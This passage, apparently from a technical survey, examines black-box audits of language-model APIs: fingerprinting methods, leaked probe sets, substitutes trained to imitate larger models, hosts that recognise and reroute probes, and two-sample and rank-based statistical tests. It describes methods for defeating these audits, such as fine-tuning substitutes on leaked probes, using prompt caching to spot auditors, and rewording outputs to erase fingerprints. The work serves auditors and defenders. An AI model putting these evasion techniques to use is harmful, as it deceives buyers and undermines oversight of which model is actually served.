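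The zero-error case may not describe LLMmap. Its network reduces each query and answer to 384 numbers, so it could depend on many more directions than the corrections in the experiments had. More generally, real models have many layers with nonlinear steps in between, and the auditor receives sampled text rather than a layer's output. The one-layer linear analysis explains why narrow probes and simple classifiers are vulnerable to imitation, but it cannot predict how often a trained substitute will pass a particular test.

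### Training small models to pass as larger ones

Zhang, Li and Wang tested three pairs of open models, each made up of a small model and a larger one from the same family. To make the small model pass for the larger one, they trained a small add-on for it, using the larger model's answers to the kind of prompt the auditor uses.

They tested the resulting model with three fingerprinting methods. The first was LLMmap, and the second was a writing-style classifier trained to tell the two models in a pair apart by their answers to ordinary chat prompts. The third, also run on varied chat prompts, was a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. The table shows how often each method accepted the model under test as the larger one.

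| Method | Small model → larger model | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained | Real larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Gemma 1.1 2B → 7B | 12% | 95% | 92% |
| LLMmap | Qwen2 1.5B → 7B | 4% | 76% | 81% |
| LLMmap | Phi-3 mini → medium | 6% | 80% | 91% |
| Style classifier | Gemma 1.1 2B → 7B | 7% | 59% | 99% |
| Style classifier | Qwen2 1.5B → 7B | 7% | 71% | 99% |
| Style classifier | Phi-3 mini → medium | 29% | 64% | 77% |
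| Two-sample test | Gemma 1.1 2B → 7B | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| Two-sample test | Qwen2 1.5B → 7B | 33% | 40% | 97% |
| Two-sample test | Phi-3 mini → medium | 43% | 60% | 97% |

Training helped the substitutes most on LLMmap, where they passed nearly as often as the real models. On the style classifier they passed more than half the time, but the two Gemma and Qwen2 substitutes still passed much less often than the real models. Training helped least on the two-sample test.

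The training made the small models look like the larger ones without making them as capable. Their scores on three general benchmarks changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. In the clearest case, LLMmap accepted the trained Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B in 95% of trials, although it solved only about 9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with about 50% for Gemma 7B. The paper counts the steady scores as a success for the host, which doesn't want the service to get worse. But they also mean that a buyer can no longer use a pass to judge the model's quality.

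### What counts as a held-out question?

Zhang, Li and Wang trained on 80% of the prompts for each method and tested on the other 20%. For the two methods that use ordinary chat prompts, the held-out prompts were new questions. The held-out LLMmap prompts probably repeated questions from training. The study used 800 LLMmap probes, but LLMmap's default strategy has only eight queries. The 800 are most likely those eight combined with different system prompts and other surrounding text. If so, an ordinary random split would put versions of all eight queries in the training set, and the substitute would be tested on the same queries with different surrounding text.

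On that reading, the LLMmap results show what happens when a fixed set leaks, but they don't show how the substitutes would handle new identity questions. The trials also based each verdict on one query, whereas Pasquini and colleagues normally combine the answers to all eight. A substitute that answers most queries like the model it imitates, but is detectable on one, might do worse under the combined rule.

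The numbers of trials also differ widely. The style classifier had 2,000 held-out prompts. LLMmap had 100 trials, which is enough to establish that acceptance rose sharply, but not that the trained Gemma model, at 95%, does better than Gemma 7B, at 92%. The two-sample test had only 30 trials per model. Its acceptance rate for Gemma rose from 7% to 23%, or from 2 trials to 7, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in seven if training had no effect. For Qwen2, the rise was from 10 trials to 12. All the trials for a model also drew on the same pool of answers, so they contain less information than 30 separate audits would.

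### How much of the two-sample result comes from a small budget?

In each of those trials, the two-sample test compared only ten answers to a single prompt. Zhang, Li and Wang chose this small sample so that the test would need resources comparable to those of the other two methods, which use one answer per trial. With so few answers, the test accepted the untrained Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium in 43% of trials, so a host would have had a good chance of passing without any preparation.

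More answers made the test much harder to pass. The best Phi-3 substitute trained against a single method passed less than half the time once the auditor used 20 prompts with ten answers each. A Phi-3 version trained against all three methods still passed more than half the time at 30 prompts. With 50 prompts and 20 answers each, the paper reports that the test rejected every trained substitute. This is not quite consistent with the same appendix, which gives the version trained against all three methods an average *p*-value of 0.086 at a "strong" budget, while the test rejects only below 0.05. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of answers came from the same model.

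The paper's description of 1,000 answers per audit as "impractical for frequent use" seems too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues use the same number in their test of tool choice and put the cost at well under $1 per endpoint. Chat answers are longer than tool calls and cost more, but a buyer who spends heavily on a model could probably afford an occasional audit of that size.

### One substitute against several tests

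Zhang, Li and Wang trained six versions of each small model, and the table shows the highest score any version reached on each method. For Gemma, the version that LLMmap accepted 95% of the time scored only 31% on the style classifier and 13% on the two-sample test. The table's figures for those two methods, 59% and 23%, come from another version, which LLMmap accepted only 19% of the time. The table gives one set of benchmark scores per family, so it is also unclear whether every top-scoring version kept its general ability.

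A host that didn't know which test to expect would need one model that could pass all three. The combined version tries to do this by storing a separate add-on for each method and learning which to use for each prompt. LLMmap accepted it in 86%, 81% and 77% of trials for Gemma, Qwen2 and Phi-3, and the style classifier accepted it in 55%, 58% and 51%. These rates are close to the best single-method results and are the study's strongest evidence that a host could prepare for more than one known test.

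The evidence is much weaker for a test that the host did not expect. When the researchers left out the LLMmap add-on, LLMmap's acceptance rate fell to 20%, 20% and 0%. They suggest that preparing for LLMmap and the style classifier also helps with the two-sample test, but their results show no sign of a general benefit. Substitutes prepared that way passed the two-sample test in 10%, 23% and 43% of trials, compared with 7%, 33% and 43% without any training.

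Training on LLMmap's queries carried over to the style classifier in some cases. The highest Qwen2 score on that classifier (71%) and the highest Phi-3 score both came from versions trained only on those queries. Targeted training can therefore change how a model writes in general, though apparently not how well it reasons.

The style classifier may be unusually easy to pass in this way because it has only two possible verdicts. Any change that makes an answer less typical of the small model can push the verdict towards the larger one, so removing the small model's style partly amounts to imitating the larger model's. LLMmap chose among 52 models in this study, so it could also attribute such an answer to many other models. The host could also pass the style classifier without training. When the researchers showed Phi-3 mini five of the larger model's answers before each prompt, the style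 classifier accepted it 71% of the time, more often than any trained version. LLMmap never accepted it with the same five examples.

Acceptance by the style classifier rose by 4 to 7 percentage points when the training also used a copy of the classifier. Training on the target model's text alone worked nearly as well as training with access to its probabilities, so a developer can't count on preventing imitation by hiding them.

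### Posing as a model from another family

LLMmap almost never accepted the small model as its target when the two came from different families. Gemma 2B passed as Qwen2 7B in 0% of trials, and Qwen2 1.5B passed as Gemma 7B in 6%. The two-sample test accepted Gemma 2B in 33% of trials and Qwen2 1.5B in 7%, up from 0% for both before they were trained on the leaked questions.

Zhang, Li and Wang attribute this to differences in style and vocabulary between families. But the style classifier accepted the same two substitutes in 95% and 97% of trials, far more often than it accepted substitutes within a family. This may be because models from different families differ in obvious habits, such as formatting or stock openings. A classifier separating only two such models can rely on those habits, which a substitute can easily learn. Models within a family already share them, so the classifier has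 to use finer differences, which are harder to imitate.

LLMmap accepted Qwen2 1.5B's imitation of Gemma 7B in 6% of trials, but accepted its imitation of the smaller Gemma 2B in 38%. This suggests that the difference in size between the models matters as well as their family, although a seller would save little by replacing one small model with another.

All of this evidence comes from small models released in 2024, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers lacked the computing power to test larger ones. It is hard to say whether imitation would be easier or harder with a current flagship model. The gap between a flagship and its cheap substitute may be wider, which should make imitation harder, but the substitute is also a better learner than Gemma 2B was.

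### Passing the leaked questions and failing the rest

Wang and colleagues separate leaked probes from unseen ones more cleanly in a smaller experiment with their test of tool choice. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on the choices Qwen2.5 7B made in 48 tasks, then tested it on those 48 and on 12 others.

On the 48 training tasks, the test accepted the small model as the larger one, finding no sign of a difference (*p* = 1.00). On the 12 unseen tasks, it rejected the small model (*p* = 0.013). The small model had learned the answers to the leaked questions but not the preferences behind them. This result comes from one pair of models in one family, and training on more tasks or more varied ones might have carried over better.

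Instructions alone did not work even on that scale. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to behave like GPT-4o, and GPT-5.4-mini to behave like GPT-5.4. The most detailed instructions described the target's overall pattern of tool use or showed examples of its choices on other tasks. The test rejected both models every time. The examples moved them further from their targets, increasing the measured difference by 28% for GPT-4o-mini and by about 80% for GPT-5.4-mini.

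## Is it enough to keep the questions secret or to use new ones each time?

Neither remedy is enough by itself. A secret probe stays secret only until the first test, because the auditor has to send it to the host. A new probe defeats a host that has memorised the old ones, but not necessarily a host that has trained on similar prompts.

An auditor can keep one probe set private and reuse it, draw the probes for each test at random from a large private pool, or use each probe once and discard it. These remedies close different leakage routes:

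| Leakage route | Secret fixed set | Private pool | Single-use probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Use in a test | Open after the first test | Slower | Closed |
| Proof of ownership | Open after the first proof | Slower | Closed |
| Sharing between hosts | Open after the first test | Slower | Closed |
| Inference from the method | Open | Open | Open |

The last row assumes that the host knows the auditor's method. An auditor can hide the method as well, but then nobody else can check the verdict, and the host still sees what the probes look like in every test.

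### A secret set protects the first test

A buyer who writes ten questions and keeps them secret has an advantage the first time they are used. The host can't have trained on them, so in the ten-probe example an unprepared substitute passes about 1% of the time. If the host then logs all ten and trains on them, the substitute passes the next test with those questions about 99.9% of the time, and the buyer couldn't tell from the answers that the set had leaked.

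A buyer may need only one test before paying for a small job, but a long subscription requires more than one, because a relay can change the model at any time.

### Drawing from a private pool

With a large pool, the host doesn't know which of the questions it has seen will come up again. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 probes, 60 of them have leaked, and each test draws 10 at random. As before, a trained substitute matches a leaked probe with probability 0.95 and any other with probability 0.30. Its chance of a match on a randomly drawn probe is

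$$0.06 \times 0.95 + 0.94 \times 0.30 = 0.339.$$

The chance of at least 7 matches in 10 is then about 2%. It was 64% when 6 questions from a fixed set of 10 had leaked, even though the host had learned only a tenth as many questions.

The protection weakens as more of the pool leaks:

| Leaked probes out of 1,000 | Substitute passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 60 | 2% |
| 200 | 8% |
| 500 | 45% |
| 600 | 62% |
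| 1,000 | 99.9% |

With 600 probes leaked, the substitute does about as well as it did with 6 out of 10 leaked. Its success depends on the share that has leaked, and a pool helps because the host has to collect hundreds of probes to reach the same share.

The auditor's own tests reveal the probes to the host. If each test draws 10 probes from the full pool of 1,000 and the host keeps its logs, the share it has seen after $t$ tests averages $1 - 0.99^t$. After 6 tests it has seen about 59 probes, close to the 60 in the example. It has seen half the pool after 69 tests and 63% after 100, when a trained substitute would pass about 68% of the time. At one test a month, 100 tests would take more than eight years. If an auditor tested 50 sellers a month and the sellers shared their logs, they would see that 63% in two months.

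The number of different tests a pool allows is a poor measure of its safety. In Bruckner's proposed protocol, the auditor samples prompts from a fixed pool. If the pool has 40 prompts (ten requests in four languages), an auditor can choose 16 of them in about 63 billion ways, but a host that trains on all 40 is ready for any of those choices.

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) proposes that developers who want to trace copied models prepare a pool of fingerprints in advance and draw a different subset for each check. The paper calls these checks independent, which is reasonable if the host doesn't log them, but if it does, each check weakens the next. The main evaluation uses a fixed registry of 20 fingerprints per protected model, so it doesn't show how long a large pool would last.

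A pool is also a single secret. Anyone who steals the file learns all 1,000 probes at once, however carefully the auditor rationed them.

### Using each probe once

If the auditor never repeats a probe, the host gains nothing by memorising it. The substitute's chance of passing stays at about 1% in every test, provided that training on old probes doesn't help with new ones. But each test uses up 10 probes, so a pool of 1,000 lasts for only 100 tests. An auditor who tests 50 sellers a month would run out after two months.

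The auditor could make the pool last longer by using each probe once *per seller*. Every seller would still see only new questions, and the pool would cover 100 tests of each seller, however many there were. This works only if sellers don't share logs or buy from the same supplier. The near-identical results from three resellers described earlier give reason to doubt that.

To replace a probe, the auditor has to write a new question, learn how the target model answers it and, ideally, check that likely substitutes answer differently. If the target model is closed, the auditor has to send the question to its developer, who may be the suspect.

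Without that screening, some probes will be weak. If an untrained substitute matched each new probe with probability 0.50 instead of 0.30, it would pass the ten-probe test 17% of the time. Using 20 probes with a pass mark of 16 would reduce this to 0.6%, while the target model would still pass 99.7% of the time. But the pool would last for only 50 tests, which is one month's work for the auditor with 50 sellers.

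Scripts that generate probes on demand, like those released with *KBF*, remove the need for a stockpile. An auditor who uses each probe only once also loses little by publishing the probes after a test.

### How many secret questions fit in one model?

A buyer can write new probes when the old ones run out, but a developer who implants fingerprints can't add secret pairs to a copy that someone else already holds. The developer therefore has to implant every pair they will ever use before releasing the model.

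Nasery and colleagues tried to implant as many pairs as possible because they treat each pair as lost after one use. Earlier schemes could not hold enough pairs to use each one only once.

Their method, *Perinucleus sampling*, starts with natural-looking prompts. For each prompt, they run the unmodified model and rank the possible next tokens by probability. They set aside the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, then pick the secret answer at random from the next few tokens in the ranking.

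Suppose the six most likely tokens have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 12%, 6%, 4% and 3%, and the threshold is 80%. The first three add up to 82%, so the method excludes them and picks the answer from the other three. Such an answer is unusual enough that an unrelated model will rarely give it, but plausible enough that the developer can teach it without changing the model much. Teaching a completely random answer would require a larger change, and thousands of such changes would damage the model.

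The developer then trains the model on the pairs. To protect the model's other abilities, Nasery and colleagues keep the weights close to their original values and mix ordinary text into the training. They implanted 24,576 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier schemes allowed, without degrading its general performance.

They suggest that 10 pairs per test is a good trade-off. At that rate, 24,576 pairs would last for 2,457 tests, or about four years at 50 tests a month. The defence against colluding licensees, described earlier, also uses pairs from this set.

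Some pairs stop working when whoever holds the copy trains it further. After ordinary fine-tuning of a model with 8,192 pairs, more than 60% still worked. The developer can't tell in advance which ones will still work, so the decision rule has to allow for misses. If each pair survives with probability 0.60, a copy gives at least 4 of 10 secret answers about 95% of the time. An unrelated model that gives each answer with probability 0.05 would give at least 4 about 0.1% of the time.

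The 0.05 is an assumption about other models. The random choice among three tokens guarantees only that an unrelated model gives the secret answer with probability at most 1/3. At that rate, the same rule would wrongly flag an unrelated model 44% of the time. To prove a match without relying on the assumption, a developer would need many more pairs per test, so the stock would run out sooner.

The survival figure also depends on Nasery and colleagues' assumption that the host doesn't know the distribution from which the developer drew the prompts. A host that knew it could train the copy on similar prompts, and fewer pairs might survive. A large stock protects the developer against losing particular pairs, but not against a host that knows the distribution.

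### Hosts that never need to identify the questions

A host can also defeat secret probes without identifying them, by altering all its answers. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that an informed host could make every Perinucleus fingerprint fail while the pairs stayed secret and the model remained useful. A larger stock of pairs doesn't help, because each new pair fails in the same way.

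Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, report a similar result for natural fingerprints. They used a second language model to reword answers. With the most effective rewording instructions, LLMmap identified the right model in only 24% of trials, compared with 90–100% for the same nine models without rewording. The reworded answers stayed close in meaning to the originals but often lost their exact wording.

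Both results concern removing a fingerprint, but general rewording would not help a dishonest seller pass off a substitute as a specific model. In 17% of the same trials, LLMmap named the model that had done the rewording. Secrecy is therefore more useful to a buyer checking a seller than to a developer looking for copies of its own model.

### A smaller set costs less to run and less to learn

The pool lasts longer if each test uses fewer probes, which is one reason to look for the most informative ones. Kurian and colleagues tried to automate the search by having Llama 3.3 70B generate 50 questions, including some about the model's own training, contested moral issues and practical tasks. They collected answers from nine small open models, running each with 75 random combinations of temperature and a penalty for repeated words.

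The researchers used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. At each step, the program either added a question to the set or stopped. When it stopped, the researchers trained LLMmap's classifier from scratch on the answers to the chosen questions. The reward rose with the classifier's accuracy and fell if the set grew too large.

The three questions the program chose identified the right model in 169 of 180 trials (93.89%), compared with 148 (82.22%) for three questions chosen at random from the same pool. The gap is a rough estimate because the comparison appears to use only one random set, and another could have done better or worse. One model, SmolLM2, accounts for 8 of the 21 extra correct identifications, and the random questions did slightly better on Gemma 7B. The tests left out system prompts, so the scores are not comparable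 with LLMmap's 90% for its first three queries.

Sending three questions costs less than sending eight, and Kurian and colleagues point out that fewer queries are also less likely to attract attention. But a host that learns which three questions are used has only three sets of answers to imitate, and even one leaked question compromises a third of the test. If the questions were instead drawn at random from the same pool each time, the host would have to learn all 50 to be prepared.

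Optimising the choice of questions also makes it predictable. The pool contains 19,600 possible sets of three, but the search kept returning the same one. Kurian and colleagues printed all 50 questions, so a host could run a similar search and might find the same three. Drawing questions at random makes the test unpredictable but lowers accuracy by about 12 percentage points in this experiment. Sending more questions would probably recover some of that loss.

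An auditor can compromise by discarding the weakest questions from a large pool and drawing at random from the rest, but the pool still has to be private. Kurian and colleagues list their dependence on a fixed pool as a limitation because better questions may exist outside it, not because hosts might learn the ones inside.

### Does it help to change the wording?

Rewording is the easiest way to get a new prompt. Bruckner's protocol lets the auditor replace a prompt from the battery with a paraphrase. A host that looks for exact copies of known prompts would miss the paraphrase, but a model trained on the original might still give the trained answer, because language models usually respond to paraphrases in similar ways. The fingerprint depends on this similarity, because if the target's answer changed with every rewording, the auditor would have no reference to compare it with.

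*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how two models' answers shift when someone alters the prompt, to find out whether a suspect model derives from an original one.

The test starts with four programming problems from HumanEval, a public benchmark, each cut to its first 20 words. The method makes four altered versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. Each model answers every original and altered prompt 10 times, giving 200 answers per model. An existing language network turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the method averages the 10 lists for each prompt.

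Subtracting the average for the original prompt from the average for an altered version gives the direction in which the answer moved. The method scales these changes to the same length so that a few large ones don't dominate. Let $a_i$ be the original model's change for the $i$-th altered prompt, $b_i$ the suspect's change for the same prompt, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ each model's average change. The score over all 16 alterations is

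$$\tau = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} (a_i - \bar a)\cdot(b_i - \bar b).$$

The dot product is large when both models' answers move in the same direction. But misspellings may affect many models alike. For example, if all models tend to write shorter answers to garbled prompts, that similarity isn't evidence of common origin. Subtracting the averages removes such shared tendencies and leaves the part of each change that varies from one altered prompt to another.

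Han and colleagues compared 13 original models with 149 suspects, some derived from the originals and some unrelated. A derived model scored higher than an unrelated one in about 78% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of unrelated models, the method caught about 40% of derived ones. They cite 63% and 25% for LLMmap on the same benchmark. The method is an improvement, but it still misses about 60% of derived models, so a suspect it doesn't flag may still be derived.

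The researchers also shuffled the suspect's changes so that they no longer lined up with the right alterations. Shuffling them across all four problems reduced performance to chance, while shuffling them only among alterations of the same problem lowered it from 78% to about 75%. Most of the signal depends on which problem the prompt came from, and the exact misspelling adds only a little. Comparing changes might still make imitation harder, because a host would have to reproduce the pattern of differences between answers as well as the answers themselves.

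Nobody has shown that keeping the questions secret or using new ones each time is enough. The derived models in the benchmark were ordinary variants with further training, lower-precision weights or different sampling settings. Han and colleagues did not test a host that trains on altered prompts to change the result.

The auditor can produce many alterations, since there are 15,504 ways to choose 5 words out of 20, even before deciding which letters to swap. But they are all misspellings of the same few words. A host that knew the method could generate its own misspelled programming problems, and training on some of them might carry over to the rest.

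### A new probe and a new kind of probe

A probe that no host has seen can still be useless if training on earlier probes has taught the substitute how to answer it. Suppose the auditor uses ten new probes, but training on similar prompts has raised the substitute's chance of matching on each from 0.30 to 0.70. The substitute now passes about 65% of the time, as often as it would if 6 probes in a fixed set of 10 had leaked.

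A probe counts as new if the host can't make the substitute more likely to give the target model's answer by training it on everything the host has seen or could generate from what it knows. Changing a date, name or wording doesn't guarantee this, and neither does random generation if the generator always produces the same sort of question. Whether a probe is new also depends on the host, since one that has logged a hundred audits can prepare for prompts that would surprise a host new to audits.

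The evidence on how far training carries over to new questions is mixed. In the experiment on tool choice described earlier, a small model learned 48 tasks and failed on 12 new ones of the same general kind. But Zhang, Li and Wang found that trained substitutes passed a style classifier more than half the time on chat prompts they had not seen in training. The difference may lie in what the probes measure. A preference for one tool over another can vary from task to task, while a writing style shows up in nearly every answer, so a substitute that has learned the style can use it on new prompts.

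*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) compares new probes with new kinds of probe more clearly, though it covers recognising probes, not imitating the answers. A classifier trained on known kinds of probe recognised 98% of probes of those kinds. It missed fill-in-the-blank questions about facts when its training included none, but caught 40% of them after a single example.

An auditor can therefore gain more by changing the kind of question than by writing a hundred more of the old kind. Mixing several kinds in one test also helps, because a host that has prepared for identity questions may be unprepared for questions about obscure numbers or choices between tools. But a kind of question also leaks through use. Every host that logs the first test with fill-in-the-blank questions learns to expect them next time, and inventing another kind takes far more work than writing another question.

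## Do the questions have to look like ordinary use?

The questions have to look like ordinary use if the host may be dishonest. A host that can tell probes from customers' requests can send the probes to the target model and everything else to a substitute. This takes no training, and the auditor can't detect it from the answers, because they come from the target model. Even a new, secret probe whose answer no substitute could imitate is useless if the host recognises it as a probe.

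Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe such a host as a mixture of two models. For a prompt $x$, the chance that it returns the answer $y$ is

$$P_{\text{host}}(y \mid x) = (1-q(x))\,P_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) + q(x)\,P_{\text{substitute}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $q(x)$ is the probability that the host sends prompt $x$ to the substitute. It can depend on the prompt and on anything the host has seen before. If $q(x)$ is 0 for every prompt the auditor sends, the auditor tests only the target model, even if customers receive the substitute, and no decision rule can detect the substitution.

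A host can pass without recognising every probe. In the ten-probe example, a host that recognises each probe with probability 0.9 passes about 98% of the time, as often as one that diverts a random tenth of its requests. But the host that recognises probes can give the substitute to nearly all its customers, so they are much worse off.

A dishonest seller loses little money by mistaking a customer's request for a probe. Suppose the substitute model saves 80% of the cost of each request. If a filter wrongly sends 5% of customers' requests to the target model, the saving falls to 76%. The seller can therefore use a broad filter, which may catch probes that are only slightly odd. By contrast, someone hiding a copied model can't forward suspicious prompts to the target, since that is the model they are hiding. They have to refuse to answer or alter the answer, so customers caught by mistake get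 worse service.

A prompt can stand out because of its content or because it is sent repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues point to prompt caching, in which a host stores recent prompts to avoid repeating work. The host can use the same cache to recognize prompts it has seen before.

### Why benchmark questions are easy to recognise

Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song studied model substitution in April 2025 and showed, according to Zhu and colleagues, that a host can escape detection by quantizing the model, substituting at random or evading benchmarks, which are published question sets for measuring a model's ability. A fixed benchmark is a leaked probe set. Its wording is public and rarely changes, so a host can recognise its questions by comparing text. The buyer can then learn from a good score which model answers benchmark questions, but not which model answers everything else.

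Benchmarks are a poor identity test even if the host treats them like any other prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, note that outside auditors usually set the model to output its most likely token at every step. This checks only which token ranks first, although customers often receive answers sampled using all the probabilities. Benchmark answers also tend to be short, while customers want code, summaries and conversation.

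### LLMmap against a host that knows its strategy

As described earlier, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half when a simulated host replaced answers that gave away the model's identity. Pasquini and colleagues had the host search the answers for names and refusal wording because a list of banned prompts would miss paraphrases. They targeted questions about identity and harmful requests because these gave LLMmap the most information and were the easiest to detect reliably. A model words its refusals in much the same way each time, so LLMmap can use the wording to identify the model and the host can search for it.

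The researchers then replaced both families with other kinds of queries, and accuracy returned to about its original level. The host could filter those too, but customers would begin to notice. For example, LLMmap's milder queries include one about whether racism is wrong, and a host that altered all answers to such questions would be interfering with ordinary conversation.

Pasquini and colleagues also tried prompts not designed for fingerprinting. They drew three random sets of 30 from Stanford Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 everyday instructions, such as rewriting a sentence or finding synonyms. LLMmap still reached about 90% accuracy, but it needed many more queries than with its default set, where three are enough to reach the same accuracy.

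They argue that a host could not tell such probes from honest use if the auditor drew them uniformly from honest users' prompts. That is true, but Alpaca isn't a sample of any particular host's traffic. A request for synonyms may stand out on a relay whose customers mostly send long programming tasks. The host can also download Alpaca and look for its prompts. A buyer's own past requests would be a better source.

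### Ordinary prompts carry less evidence

An everyday prompt usually separates two models less sharply than a specialised one. Suppose the target model matches the expected answer to an everyday prompt with probability 0.60 and the substitute with probability 0.45, instead of the 0.95 and 0.30 for a specialised probe. The auditor would need about 235 everyday prompts to keep both false acceptance and false rejection near 1%, while the ten specialised probes achieved slightly better error rates.

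Sending more prompts can attract attention, especially if they arrive together or repeat. But 235 varied requests spread over a week may be less conspicuous than eight strange ones, and the auditor gains more from the longer test if the host would have recognised most of the eight. Prompts that a search program has optimised to tell models apart can look even stranger. The later section on testing covers this problem.

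A trained classifier such as LLMmap's must also be retrained whenever the prompts change. With 30 prompts, 42 models and 75 combinations of settings for each model, the auditor would have to collect 94,500 answers before the first test. A buyer who only wants to know whether a host runs one particular model can avoid this by comparing the host's answers directly with that model's.

### Comparing two sets of answers

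Gao and colleagues use a *two-sample test*, which compares a set of the target model's answers with a set of the host's answers to the same prompts. The test doesn't require an expected answer to each prompt, so it works on prompts that have many good answers.

It needs a measure of how far apart the two sets are. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) starts from a *kernel*, a function $k$ that scores how alike two answers are. If $y$ and $y'$ are two independent answers from the target, and $z$ and $z'$ are two from the host, then

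$$\text{MMD} = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2E[k(y,z)],$$

where $E$ is the average over all possible draws. If the models are the same, answers from different sources are as alike on average as answers from one source, and the MMD is zero.

Suppose the prompt asks for a coin flip. The target answers heads 70% of the time and the host 40%. Let the kernel be 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the target agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, two from the host with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.46$. The MMD is $0.58 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.46 = 0.18$.

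Even if the models are identical, the discrepancy between real samples will rarely be exactly zero. Suppose the auditor gets 7 heads in 10 answers from the target and 4 in 10 from the host. To find out how often chance would produce such a gap, the auditor mixes the 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, recalculates the discrepancy and repeats this many times. About 37% of random splits give a gap at least as large, so these answers are no evidence of a substitute. With 70 heads in 100 answers against 40 in 100, fewer than one random split in 10,000 would give a gap that large.

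The exact-match kernel suits short answers with few options. Wang and colleagues use it in their test of tool choices, where it reduces the MMD to the squared differences between how often each source picks each tool. The exact-match kernel fails on paragraphs because even a single model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Gao and colleagues therefore use a *Hamming* kernel, which counts the positions at which two texts agree. "The bank has offices in London" and "The bank has branches in Paris" agree at four of six words.

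Their main experiments used 25 prompts, each a short excerpt from Wikipedia in one of five languages that the model had to continue. They sampled an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, and set the test to flag an identical model 5% of the time. The test's *power*, the chance that it flags a host whose model differs, had a median of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a hidden statistical watermark in their output. The test was much weaker against the mildest change, storing the weights as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

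Swapping in another model was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test detected swaps in every trial except between some pairs within the Llama family, such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, where it detected the swap in 75% of trials. Outputs were more similar between models of the same family than between models of the same size. A smaller model from the advertised model's family is therefore likely to be the hardest substitute for a buyer to detect, and it is also an obvious choice for a seller who wants to save money.

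The prompts don't have to concern whatever the host changed, so an auditor can catch a change with ordinary prompts without guessing what it was. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B further on code. Even after a single pass through the training data, the test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text.

This test was used in the audit of commercial Llama endpoints mentioned earlier, and it was the hardest of three methods for trained substitutes to pass. The prompts can come from any task, but the usual design is easy to recognise because it sends each one ten times, which few customers would do. Zhu and colleagues include this test among those that a host could detect with the help of prompt caching.

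### One answer per prompt

Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based test to avoid repetition. It takes 100 different prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sends each one once. The auditor does the repeated sampling on their own computer, using a trusted copy of the target model.

The test gives each answer a single score. At every position in the answer, the trusted copy ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and the test records the rank of the token that appears. The score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks. An answer containing only first choices scores 0, and an answer with many unlikely tokens scores higher.

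The auditor then asks where the host's answer falls among the scores the target model would normally get. The coin flip shows why this position is spread evenly, or *uniformly*, between 0 and 1 if the models are the same. The target answers heads with probability 0.7, so heads ranks first and has the lower score. Let every heads answer take a random position between 0 and 0.7, and every tails answer a random position between 0.7 and 1. If the host runs the target model:

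- 70% of its answers are heads, spread evenly over 70% of the line;
- 30% are tails, spread evenly over the other 30%.

The answers are then spread uniformly, so any stretch of the line receives a share of them equal to its length. If the host runs a substitute that outputs tails 60% of the time, 60% of the positions fall in the top 30% of the line.

Longer answers have far too many possible scores to list, so the auditor estimates the position from a sample. The trusted copy answers the same prompt $m = 100$ times, and the auditor counts how many of those answers score lower than the host's. If the host runs the same model, its answer is simply one more draw from the same distribution, and nothing marks it out from the other 100. It is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere between when the auditor sorts all 101 by score:

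$$P(\text{exactly } k \text{ reference answers score lower}) = \frac{1}{m+1}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, m.$$

Random draws break any ties, as they did for the coin. This argument holds for every prompt, however hard or open-ended, so the auditor can combine positions from 100 unrelated prompts.

The last step measures how far the positions are from an even spread. Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic, here called $W$. It puts the $n$ positions in order, from the lowest, $u_1$, to the highest, $u_n$, and compares them with evenly spaced points:

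$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_i - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

Positions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give about 0.02, while 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.51. The auditor rejects the host if uniform positions would give a value at least as large as the observed one less than 5% of the time.

Uniform positions don't prove the models are the same. Different answers can have the same score, so a substitute that chose unlikely tokens about as often as the target would pass. Deviations can also cancel out if a substitute scores unusually high on some prompts and unusually low on others.

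Zhu and colleagues measured power while the host sent anywhere from none to all of its requests to the altered model, then averaged over that range. A test that couldn't detect the change would average about 0.05, its false alarm rate. They gave the two-sample test the same 100 requests, as ten prompts with ten answers each. The table shows the average power of both tests against quantized models.

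| Altered model | Rank-based test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

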